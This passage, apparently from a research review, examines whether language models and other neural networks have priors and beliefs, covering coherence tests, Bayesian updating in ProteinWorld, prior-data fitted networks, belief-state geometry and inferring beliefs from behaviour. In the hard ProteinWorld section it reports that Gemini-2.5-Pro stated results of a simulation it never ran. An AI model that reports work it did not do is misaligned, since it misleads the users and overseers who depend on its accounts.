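| Rewording makes no difference | At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan: 3% | A death toll that reaches four figures: 10% |

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a new chat, the models violated the requirements in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they asked related questions in one chat, so that the model could see its previous answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Qwen-2.5-32B, the oldest of the three models, also improved markedly. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation shared across separate chats.

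The rates overstate the problem somewhat, because Filbry and colleagues count any deviation and the program picked answers partly at random. A model with one stable opinion and slightly noisy reports would often fail. Some of the rewordings are also inexact. Qwen-2.5-32B gave a 70% chance that courts would block certain limits on mail-in ballots and a 60% chance that they would strike them down. This counts as a violation, although a court can suspend a rule without striking it down. But noise and loose wording can't easily explain the Donbass answers, which differ by 20 percentage points in the wrong direction.

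In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the size of such violations using 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text, and the other asked whether it did not. The sum of Qwen3.8-27B's two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when they came from the first token of the answer and 0.122 when the model stated them. In 196 of the pairs, the first-token probabilities favored "no" for both the statement and its negation. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the average difference was 0.064, about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce.

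Language models don't always give incoherent probabilities across separate questions. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the requirement that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. A system that does give incoherent probabilities may still have beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can really hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities, as people often do. But if the stated probabilities are incoherent, they can't all be faithful reports of one prior.

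Coherent answers within a chat are weaker evidence of a single prior than they seem, because a model that has written "50%" for a Democratic win can answer the opposite question by subtracting from 100. Suppose it answers 50% and 50% in one chat, but in another chat, with the questions reversed, it gives 55% to a non-Democrat and then 45% to a Democrat. Neither chat allows a Dutch book, yet the model's priors differ between them. A model's beliefs can even change within one chat without making its answers inconsistent. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose an item and answer questions about it. The model's belief about which item it chose could drift to another while all its answers remained consistent with one another.

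A defender of the single prior could reply that the two chats put the model in different local states, and a system may have different beliefs in different states. But if both sets of beliefs come from one prior, the difference between them must be due to evidence, and being asked "Will someone other than a Democrat win?" is hardly evidence about who will win.

### Working out a posterior

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models can update correctly when the prompt supplies the prior. They built ProteinWorld, an environment that generates fictional proteins so that a model cannot rely on memorized facts. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, the statistics of its properties and some experimental results. The model has to work out the probability of each protein given those results.

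In one example there are four proteins, each with a prior of 1/4, and an experiment that measures a property as −1.4657. According to the bell curves in the prompt, the density at this value is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for one called Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Since the priors are equal, they cancel, and the posterior for Xylocorein is

0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967.

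Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357, which is the right order but not the right probabilities. With reasoning, it gave 0.967 and 0.033, which are exactly right.

The full experiment had five worlds with eight proteins each. Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning, and none updated accurately, even in the simple version of the task, where the answer has an exact formula. The models ended up giving the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three newer models came very close to the correct posteriors regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent did. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or answers cut short when the model ran out of room to reason.

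Training can also help with a particular task. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues report in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) that a model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian's flight recommendations matched them 84% of the time, while one trained on travelers' actual choices matched them 69% of the time.

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another in complicated ways and no formula gives the answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognized this and correctly identified simulation as the way to proceed. Without a tool for running code, it then reported the results of a simulation that it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it oversimplified and ruled out two proteins that were still live possibilities. With code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the reference answer:

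| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

The zeros are especially harmful in a series of experiments, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Across all the hard tasks, code brought Gemini-2.5-Pro's posteriors close to the reference and let it identify proteins as successfully as the ideal agent.

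### Having a prior of one's own

These results show that a language model can use a prior it is given, which is different from having one of its own. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplies the prior. If it had given Nebulase a prior of 98% and Xylocorein 2%, the right answer for Xylocorein would have been 37% instead of 97%, and a model that reasons well should give that answer.

A second experiment by Filbry and colleagues relied more on the model's own judgments. The model tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. For each animal on a list, the researchers asked the model how likely each answer would be if that were the animal, and combined these probabilities by Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the model's overall judgment of how well each animal fit all the answers. The models soon became inconsistent without reasoning, but Gemma-4-31B with reasoning stayed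 mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Even here the prior comes from the procedure rather than the model, since every animal on the list starts with the same probability, whether it is a dog or an aardvark. The procedure also adds new animals during the game, which a strict Bayesian could not do, because an animal with zero prior probability could never gain any. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model's judgments about individual answers fit its judgments about whole games, but it doesn't test how probable the model considered each animal at the start.

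A researcher could try to construct a single prior by averaging over chats. In the invented election example, the average is 47.5% for a Democrat and 52.5% for someone else. These add up to 100% because an average of coherent priors is always coherent. The researcher still has to choose which chats to include and how much weight to give each.

The average also won't update as a single prior should. Suppose one kind of chat gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, for an average of 0.5. Then both receive evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, the first moves to 0.50 and the second to 0.94, and their average is 0.72. A single agent that started at 0.5 would have moved to 0.80. To get 0.80 from the two chats, the researcher would have to reweight the average herself, giving more weight to the chat that had assigned the evidence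 a higher probability.

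## How training gives a network its prior

A researcher can infer a language model's prior from its outputs by averaging its answers over many chats. One can also infer a network's prior from how it was trained. The clearest case is a network whose designer chose a prior and trained the network to make the predictions that follow from it.

### Training on tasks drawn from a prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs. They use a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The designer needs only a program that can generate random tasks from the prior. Training repeats four steps:

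1. Draw a task from the prior, such as a coin with a particular bias.
2. Use the task to generate a small data set, and hide one of the answers.
3. Have the network give a probability to each possible value of the hidden answer, based on the rest of the data.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly, so that it would have given the true answer a higher probability.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user enters a real data set, and the network outputs its prediction in one pass.

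No step in this procedure applies Bayes' rule, but the network still learns to predict as Bayes' rule would. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. For each task, the program picks one of them with equal probability and tosses it twice. The network receives the result of the first toss and gives a probability of heads on the second. In 1,000 tasks, the expected counts are:

| Coin | Tasks | First toss heads | Both tosses heads |
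|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| B | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 340 |

The network receives the input "heads" in 500 tasks, and the second toss lands heads in 340 of them, or 68%. If the network answers this input with a probability q, its average prediction error in bits is

−0.68 log₂ q − 0.32 log₂(1 − q).

This is 1 at q = 0.5, 0.962 at q = 0.8 and 0.904 at its minimum, q = 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same value of q. After one head, the probability of coin A is 400/500 = 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

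Müller and colleagues prove that a network's error, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, is smallest when its predictions equal the exact Bayesian ones. The proof doesn't guarantee that a given network can represent those predictions or that training will produce them.

If the designer had picked coin A for 90% of the tasks, the best prediction after one head would have been 0.78. Two networks with the same architecture would then give different answers to the same input because their weights differ. In the circuit example, the diagnostic program did not contain the modeler's prior. A PFN's designer also chooses the prior, but training builds its effects into the machine, and anyone with the weights can compute the resulting predictions without asking her.

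We may still be unable to tell from the predictions which hypotheses the designer had in mind. Suppose a second designer uses fair coins for 64% of the tasks, two-headed coins for 18% and two-tailed coins for 18%. This prior gives the same predictions as the original one for every sequence of up to three tosses. The predictions first differ at the fourth toss, where the probability of heads after three heads is 0.79 under the original prior and 0.85 under the second. If no training task is longer than three tosses, the two designers are training the same predictor.

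### How close the match is

Müller and colleagues first tested PFNs on Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves, where the exact predictions are known. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the prior was too complicated to compute the predictions exactly, the PFN approximated them better than two standard methods did and was more than 200 times as fast.

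A transformer can agree with the exact Bayesian method for its training prior simply because both find the right answer. *Universal priors* (2026) therefore tested a transformer on cases where that method does badly. The transformer made nearly the same errors, which is better evidence that it had acquired the prior than agreement on right answers would be.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, ruled out memorization as an explanation by using a task in which each sequence has its own secret pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, and training used 100,000. After five pairs, the correct prediction for a new input gives each of the 15 unused outputs a probability of 1/15. A small transformer's predictions for new inputs differed from the correct ones by an average of 2.7 percentage points in total variation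 distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). The average was 1.8 points on a second task, which involved tracking a hidden state. Simpler networks of similar size, without attention or memory, failed badly on both tasks. The correct predictions were the same for every network, so the difference came from the architectures.

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN's designers trained it on about 130 million synthetic data sets from randomly generated models of cause and effect, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). Such a prior is useful only if real tables resemble the synthetic ones. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents recent models trained only on synthetic tables, states this condition. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) tests it by checking whether each real benchmark task has a synthetic task close to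 it. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) aims to improve the synthetic prior itself, and notes that a later model, TabDPT, was trained without synthetic data.

### Posteriors in a network's activations

A network's next-token prediction can leave out much of what can be inferred from its input. For example, a source might endlessly repeat the pattern 0, 1, random digit. A predictor that starts at an unknown point has to work out its position in the pattern. This source is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states by chance and emits a token at each step. Here, the hidden state is the position in the pattern.

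| Digits so far | Probability that the next position is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |

After either "0, 1" or "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the input was "0, 1" and has a 1/4 chance of being 0 if it was "1, 0". A good predictor therefore needs the posterior over hidden states, which can differ between two inputs even when their next-digit probabilities are the same.

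Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such posteriors inside small transformers. They trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and fitted a linear map from 64 of the transformer's activations to the exact posterior. This process's posteriors form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The map recovered the fractal, including for the 80% of inputs they had held back. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, every point collapsed to the center, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting.

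A second process had 36 possible posteriors, many of which gave the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the exact posteriors with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. They could find the posteriors only by combining the activations of all layers. Their results show that the network represents the posteriors, but not that it computes them by anything like Bayes' rule.

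Later experiments found systematic departures from the exact posterior. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, note that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, processes those tokens in parallel rather than one after another. They predicted the patterns in the activations by adapting the equations for optimal prediction to this constraint.

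In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers for ten million steps, and the linear map's error in recovering the posterior kept falling. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the exact posterior and may settle on something slightly different.

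A network can also favor a particular wrong structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. When the processes were independent, tracking them jointly would have taken 242 dimensions and tracking them separately took 10; the trained network used about 10. When the researchers linked the processes, so that separate tracking lost accuracy, networks still began by tracking them separately, as if they were independent, and gave this up only gradually.

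### Random weights favor simple functions

The data counted against that preference, so it came from the network. Researchers study such preferences by examining what a network computes before training, when its weights are random.

A single unit with one input shows how random weights act as a prior over functions, even though nobody specified them as one. The input x is 0 or 1, and the unit switches on if wx + b is above zero, where w and b are drawn independently at random from the same bell curve centered on zero. The unit can compute four functions: always on, always off, on only when x is 1, and on only when x is 0. The two constant functions have a probability of 3/8 each, and the other two have 1/8 each. If we require the unit to be on when x is 0, only "always on" and "on only when x is 0" fit, with probabilities in the ratio 3:1. So if we keep drawing weights until the unit fits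 this one example, it has a 75% chance of also being on when x is 1.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a larger network with seven on/off inputs and one output. It can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If these were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact a few functions came up again and again, and all of them had short descriptions. Extrapolating from these draws, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The pattern fits a bound from information theory,

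P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants for the network. The bound doesn't explain why networks have a bias at all. As *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out, it implies only that a strong bias, if there is one, will favor simplicity.

To test whether this bias toward simple functions matters, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened it by widening the spread of the initial weights. They trained networks with the original and the weakened bias on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. This is because the number of functions doubles with each extra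 bit of description. A strong bias cancels this growth, but a weaker one leaves most of the probability on complicated functions that happen to fit the examples.

### How much does this explain?

Developers train networks with gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error, rather than drawing weights at random until something fits. Gradient descent might itself favor some functions over others. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often gradient descent arrives at each function with the function's posterior probability under the random-weight prior. The two agreed well, and the paper concludes that gradient descent is not the main source of networks' bias toward certain functions.

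Others disagree. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared trained networks with random networks that fit the same few examples. Wider networks generalized better only when trained by gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of network learning, random search generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein found that depth made their networks generalize worse, so the effect of depth seems to vary with the setting.

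The amount of data may account for much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how accurate a typical random network would be if it fitted all its training images perfectly. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1. These are the results for the basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would be right 10% of the time:

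| Training images | Typical random network | Gradient descent on all images at once | Gradient descent on small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrank as the data grew, as in most of their comparisons, but it didn't disappear, and 600 images is a tiny training set. The experiment makes it hard to argue that either the architecture or gradient descent alone gives a network its prior.

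Architectures also differ in how strongly they favor simplicity. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces the bias to common components, such as units that output zero whenever their total input is negative, and finds it in transformers with random weights too. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues replaced these units with learned alternatives that favor more complex functions. This improved performance on several kinds of task, including tables of data, but helped little on images.

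More data can also overcome the bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner minimizes the combined length of its rule and a description of whatever the rule gets wrong. Suppose "green means closed" fits a plant's valve records except when the sensor sticks, and a rule that also covers stuck sensors takes 200 more bits to describe. If each exception takes 10 bits to describe, the longer rule makes up for its extra length after 20 exceptions, or 2,000 records if one record in 100 is an exception. A network trained on fewer records would tend to treat green as a sure sign of a closed valve, even though its data contained some counterexamples.

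### Three things called a prior

In the two-coin example, the word "prior" could refer to any of three things. They need not agree, as these invented numbers show:

| Prior | What it is | Probability of heads after one head |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's | Coin A for 50% of tasks, as she intended | 0.68 |
| The data's | Coin A for 55% of tasks, because of a bug in her program | 0.70 |
| The network's | Whatever prior its own predictions imply | 0.72 |

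A Bayesian predictor that outputs 0.72 after one head must have started with a prior of about 0.62 for coin A, so it would have given heads a probability of 0.57 before any toss. If the network instead outputs 0.53 before any toss, no prior over these two coins fits both outputs. The network may therefore have no single prior, which is what the martingale tests on language models were meant to detect.

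A question about what the machine believes is a question about the network's prior. The designer's intentions and the training data are evidence about that prior, and for a well-trained PFN they are excellent evidence. But in Farrugia-Roberts's long training run, a network moved away from the posterior for its data as training continued, and Shai and colleagues found a similar effect early in training with linked processes.

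The random-weight prior describes which function training is likely to produce, not the network's prior about coins. It can help explain why a network's predictions differ from those its data would justify, especially for inputs unlike any in training. Agarwal and colleagues draw a similar distinction, explaining that their transformers compute posteriors over hidden states or pairings, not over their own weights.

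A preference for simplicity can also come from the data. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depended on either the previous token or the previous two. On new sequences of the simpler kind, the transformers' predictions matched the one-token rule, although a two-token rule can fit such sequences equally well. Bayes' rule would produce this preference even if the architecture didn't favor simplicity, because a more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible sequences.

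### What carries over to language models

A general language model has no designer's prior in the PFN sense, because its developers choose which text to include but don't write down a distribution over tasks and sample from it. The data's prior exists, since some process produced the text, but nobody can state it. Müller and colleagues' result still applies in a limited way, because the best predictor of text gives each next token its true probability given the preceding text. This determines the predictions but not the hypotheses behind them, since infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, as Shai and colleagues noted in 2024. They expect networks to represent the smallest such process, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't follow from Müller and colleagues' result.

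The best predictor of text can also be wrong about the world. Suppose the valve is closed in 98% of the cases where a light like the monitor's is green, but people are ten times as likely to write about a case in which the valve is open. Closed valves then make up 98/(98 + 20), or 83%, of the cases in the text, and a model that learned from this text perfectly would give "closed" a probability of 0.83.

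*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that language models can represent posteriors over hidden states. The researchers gave six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. A linear map from the activations to the exact posteriors had a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the activations to insert a different posterior, the predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random posterior did not have this effect.

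The high R² values should be discounted somewhat, because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well, and the map also did surprisingly well when the letters came from sources with little or no memory. The edits may have worked by changing the next-letter probabilities, which are part of what a posterior implies. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only about as accurately as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) supports a more modest account in which attention collects a fixed window of recent tokens, at least in a small transformer trained on such data. Still, for most of their processes, Balcells and colleagues found information about the posterior that neither short windows nor next-letter probabilities could explain.

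The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight states subtly influenced its choice of words. A small transformer trained on this text represented the posterior over the eight states with an R² of 0.49. A readout of its activations picked the right state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. But a control network reached an R² of 0.41 after training on text with the same eight states and a different pattern of changes between them, so most of the fit came from recognizing the states and only a little from learning how they follow one another. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for posteriors that nobody had planted. Only one candidate passed both a prediction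 test and an intervention test.

These experiments all concern prediction, but developers later reward language models for good answers. That changes the best output because, as Wagner and Abend argue, a model that aims for accuracy should always give its most likely answer. If a network trained on the two coins now earns one point for each correct guess, it does best by guessing heads every time after seeing one head, whether the designer picked coin A for half of the training tasks or 90% of them. The reward therefore no longer distinguishes a 0.68 probability of heads from 0.78. The two priors would still lead to different guesses after one tail, when the probability of heads is 0.32 under equal odds and 0.62 under the other prior. Rewarding correct guesses preserves only the differences that change which answer is more likely to be right.

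After this training, the network might keep the 0.68 in its activations, since the number could be useful for other tasks, or might lose it. Developers could make the network more likely to keep the number by asking for a probability and scoring it with a rule that penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence, which makes 0.68 the best answer again.

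## Inferring belief from behavior

A network that guesses which side a coin will land on reveals only which side it considers more likely. Offering it a ticket that pays $1 on heads, at different prices, would reveal more. At 70 cents, a network with a credence of 0.78 in heads should buy the ticket, and one with a credence of 0.68 should refuse. But this inference works only if the network wants money and chooses sensibly. Every method of inferring beliefs from behavior needs some assumption about what the agent wants and how it decides.

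McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, the upstairs of McCarthy's house once became too hot. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or perhaps the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Each possibility told the household which part to check. (The culprit was a stuck valve.)

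McCarthy ascribes to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room be OK. He judges an ascription as a whole. The beliefs should be mostly consistent, include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, change reasonably as information comes in and explain, together with the goals, what the machine does. If two ascriptions explain a machine equally well, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs. He counts a machine as believing something if every reasonably good ascription includes that belief.

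If every normality set counted as reasonably good, a machine would believe only what it knows. But McCarthy expects his criteria to exclude nearly all the alternatives. He compares the task to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short.

The behavior of a simple machine may give very little evidence of what it believes. A thermostat that turns on the heat in a cold room could believe that the room is too cold and want it to be comfortable. It would act the same way if it believed that the room was too hot and wanted it hotter still. Its switching alone does not favor either account. McCarthy can reject the second because the thermostat's beliefs should match what its thermometer registers, but that argument depends on knowing how the machine works inside.

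### A robot looking for a can

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994), in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, developed a formal method for ascribing beliefs. It has four steps:

1. List the situations the agent could be in, the actions it could take and their effects.
2. Specify a utility for each possible course of events, which is a number for how much the agent values it, and the agent's rule for choosing under uncertainty.
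3. Observe what the agent does.
4. Find the sets of plausible situations for which its actions are the best ones by that rule.

Each set must be nonempty and contain only situations compatible with the agent's local state. The set therefore serves the same purpose as a normality set, but the observer infers it from the agent's actions instead of stipulating it.

In *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate the method with a robot that has to find a small can at A, B or C. The robot can recognize it from 2 meters away. Its utility is 30 minus the number of meters it travels, and its decision rule is maximin, which means choosing the plan with the best worst case.

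A is about 11 meters from the start and 4 meters from B. Suppose that B and the point midway between A and B are each about 10 meters from the start. Ignoring the small saving from seeing that a position is empty before reaching it, the utilities of three plans are:

| Plan | Can at A | Can at B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A, then to B if necessary | 19 | 15 |
| Go to B, then to A if necessary | 16 | 20 |
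| Go to the midpoint, look, then fetch the can | 18 | 18 |

A robot that considers only A or only B plausible should go straight there. If it considers both plausible, it should head for the midpoint, where the worst case is 18 rather than 15 or 16. Brafman and Tennenholtz's robot takes such a path, on the left side of the area. They explain that the robot would do better to go up the middle if it also considered C plausible, and would head further right if it considered only B and C plausible. We can therefore infer from this path that the robot treats A and B as plausible and C as implausible.

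An observer can use this to predict the robot's next moves. The robot should continue until it can see whether the can is at A or B. If it sees the can at B, its set of plausible situations shrinks to that one, and it should turn right.

The beliefs we infer from behavior depend on the decision rule as well as the utilities. Suppose a robot goes straight to B. If it uses maximin, it considers only B plausible. But if it chooses the plan with the highest best-case utility, it could consider both A and B plausible, since going to B could yield 20.

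To predict behavior over time, Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that when new information leaves some plausible situations possible, the agent still considers those situations plausible. For an agent that never forgets, they prove that beliefs change in this way exactly when they come from a ranking of the possible starting situations. So behavior can provide the kind of plausibility ordering that Friedman and Halpern needed the modeler to supply, though it may provide only part of one. From the robot's path, we can infer that A and B rank above C, but if there were a fourth position, D, we could not infer how C and D compare until the robot had found A and B empty.

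Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, under further assumptions about the agent's decision rule, a single plausibility ranking can explain all of the agent's behavior if some beliefs can explain its behavior at the start and after each complete surprise. This makes rankings convenient for prediction, but finding one that fits is weak evidence that the agent uses it. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept this and say that such an agent may have no explicit representation of beliefs.

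### Unknown goals

Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the machine's goal as known, on the grounds that people usually design machines for a purpose. The problem is much harder when an observer must also infer the goal.

Suppose a controller decides whether to open a pipe when the valve monitor's light is green. Opening the pipe brings a benefit b if the valve is closed and a cost c if the valve is open. Leaving the pipe alone brings neither. If p is the controller's credence that the valve is closed, and it maximizes expected utility, it opens the pipe when

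p·b > (1 − p)·c.

An engineer sees the controller open the pipe. This action makes sense if the controller has a credence of 0.2 that the valve is open and weighs the benefit five times as heavily as the loss, because 0.2 × 5 = 1 is more than 0.8. It also makes sense if the controller has a credence of 0.6 and weighs the two equally, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The action alone therefore doesn't show whether the controller thinks the valve is probably open or probably closed.

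The engineer could learn more by multiplying the cost by larger and larger factors until the controller stops opening the pipe. This happens when the factor reaches

(p / (1 − p)) × (b / c).

The factor is 1.25 for the controller with a credence of 0.2 and 1.5 for the one with 0.6, so the test distinguishes them. But a controller with a credence of 5/9, or about 0.56, that weighs benefit and cost equally would also stop at 1.25. No further test of this kind could distinguish it from the controller with a credence of 0.2, because the test measures only the product of the odds and the ratio b/c. If the engineer knew that b and c were equal, she could infer from a stopping point of 1.25 that the credence was 5/9.

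### Savage's theorem

In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences can determine both probabilities and utilities if there are enough of them and they obey certain axioms. The preferences are among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences obey the axioms, there is exactly one probability measure, and a utility function unique apart from its zero point and unit, for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

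To separate belief from desire, we can offer the controller a choice between two bets. The first pays $100 if the valve is closed. The second pays $100 if a random draw succeeds, which has a known chance q. Since the prize is the same, how much the controller values it shouldn't affect the choice, and the controller should switch to the second bet when q exceeds its credence that the valve is closed. Savage doesn't need a separate random device, because one of his axioms guarantees that the states can be divided into events that are each as improbable as we like.

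The value of the prize cancels only if $100 is worth the same to the controller whether the valve is open or closed. Suppose its credence is 0.2 and money is worth five times as much to it when the valve is closed. In units of what the prize is worth when the valve is open, the first bet has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1. The second has

q × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.8q.

The controller switches at q = 1/1.8 = 5/9, just as it would if its credence were 5/9 and money had the same value in every state. Savage's probability measure is unique only if we assume that an outcome's utility does not depend on the state, and we cannot confirm that assumption from the controller's choices.

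Savage's axioms also require the agent to be able to compare any two acts, including ones no machine will ever face, and its preferences must not form a cycle. It must also obey the sure-thing principle: if it would prefer one act to another whether it learned that an event had happened or that it had not, it must prefer that act before learning which. Maximin violates Savage's version of this principle, so his theorem does not apply to the robot. A controller that can only open a pipe or leave it alone reveals few of the preferences the theorem requires.

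Observers need less if they already know the probabilities. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) presents an older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which starts from an agent's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. If these preferences satisfy four axioms, they determine a utility function that represents the agent's goals, again apart from its zero point and unit. Brafman and Tennenholtz instead take the goals as given and infer the agent's beliefs.

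### Agents that may be irrational

An agent might fail to pursue its goals sensibly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents an agent as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limitations, which can lead to false beliefs.

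Even an observer who knows the environment and exactly what the agent does in every state can't separate the two parts. For any reward function and any behavior, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward. For instance, these three accounts all fit a controller that opens the pipe when the light is green and at no other time:

- It gets a reward for doing exactly this, and it always takes the most rewarding action.
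- It gets a penalty for doing exactly this, and it always takes the least rewarding action.
- It has no preferences, and it follows a fixed rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do and many neural networks seem to, does not exclude such accounts. Their reason is that all three accounts are about as short as a description of the behavior itself, and no account that yields the behavior can be much shorter. A sensible account, in which the controller wants to avoid spills and has a credence about the valve, is likely to be longer. Reversing both its reward and its planner also gives an opposite account of about the same length. Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a description depends on the language, and someone could invent a language that favors the sensible account.

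The result matters for belief because an observer who cannot identify the planner cannot identify the beliefs that influence it. For example, a controller that opens the pipe may want to avoid a spill and believe the valve is closed, or it may want to cause a spill and believe the valve is open.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which behavior alone cannot provide. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. Their result does not rule out evidence from inside the controller, such as a test that edits its stored estimate of the chance of a spill.

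### Recovering a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an observer can recover a causal model of the environment from an agent's choices if the observer knows the agent's utility function and the agent copes well with many changes to its environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others and with what probabilities, so it predicts what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable.

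The theorem has these conditions:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables make up the environment.
- The agent's decision does not change the environmental variables that its utility depends on. Classifying an image meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. If one decision were best whatever the probabilities, the agent could succeed without learning them.
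- The agent has low regret after every change in a large family, which means that its expected utility is close to the best possible. The changes include fixing a variable, altering its values by a rule, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and choosing among such changes at random. The agent may know which change has occurred.

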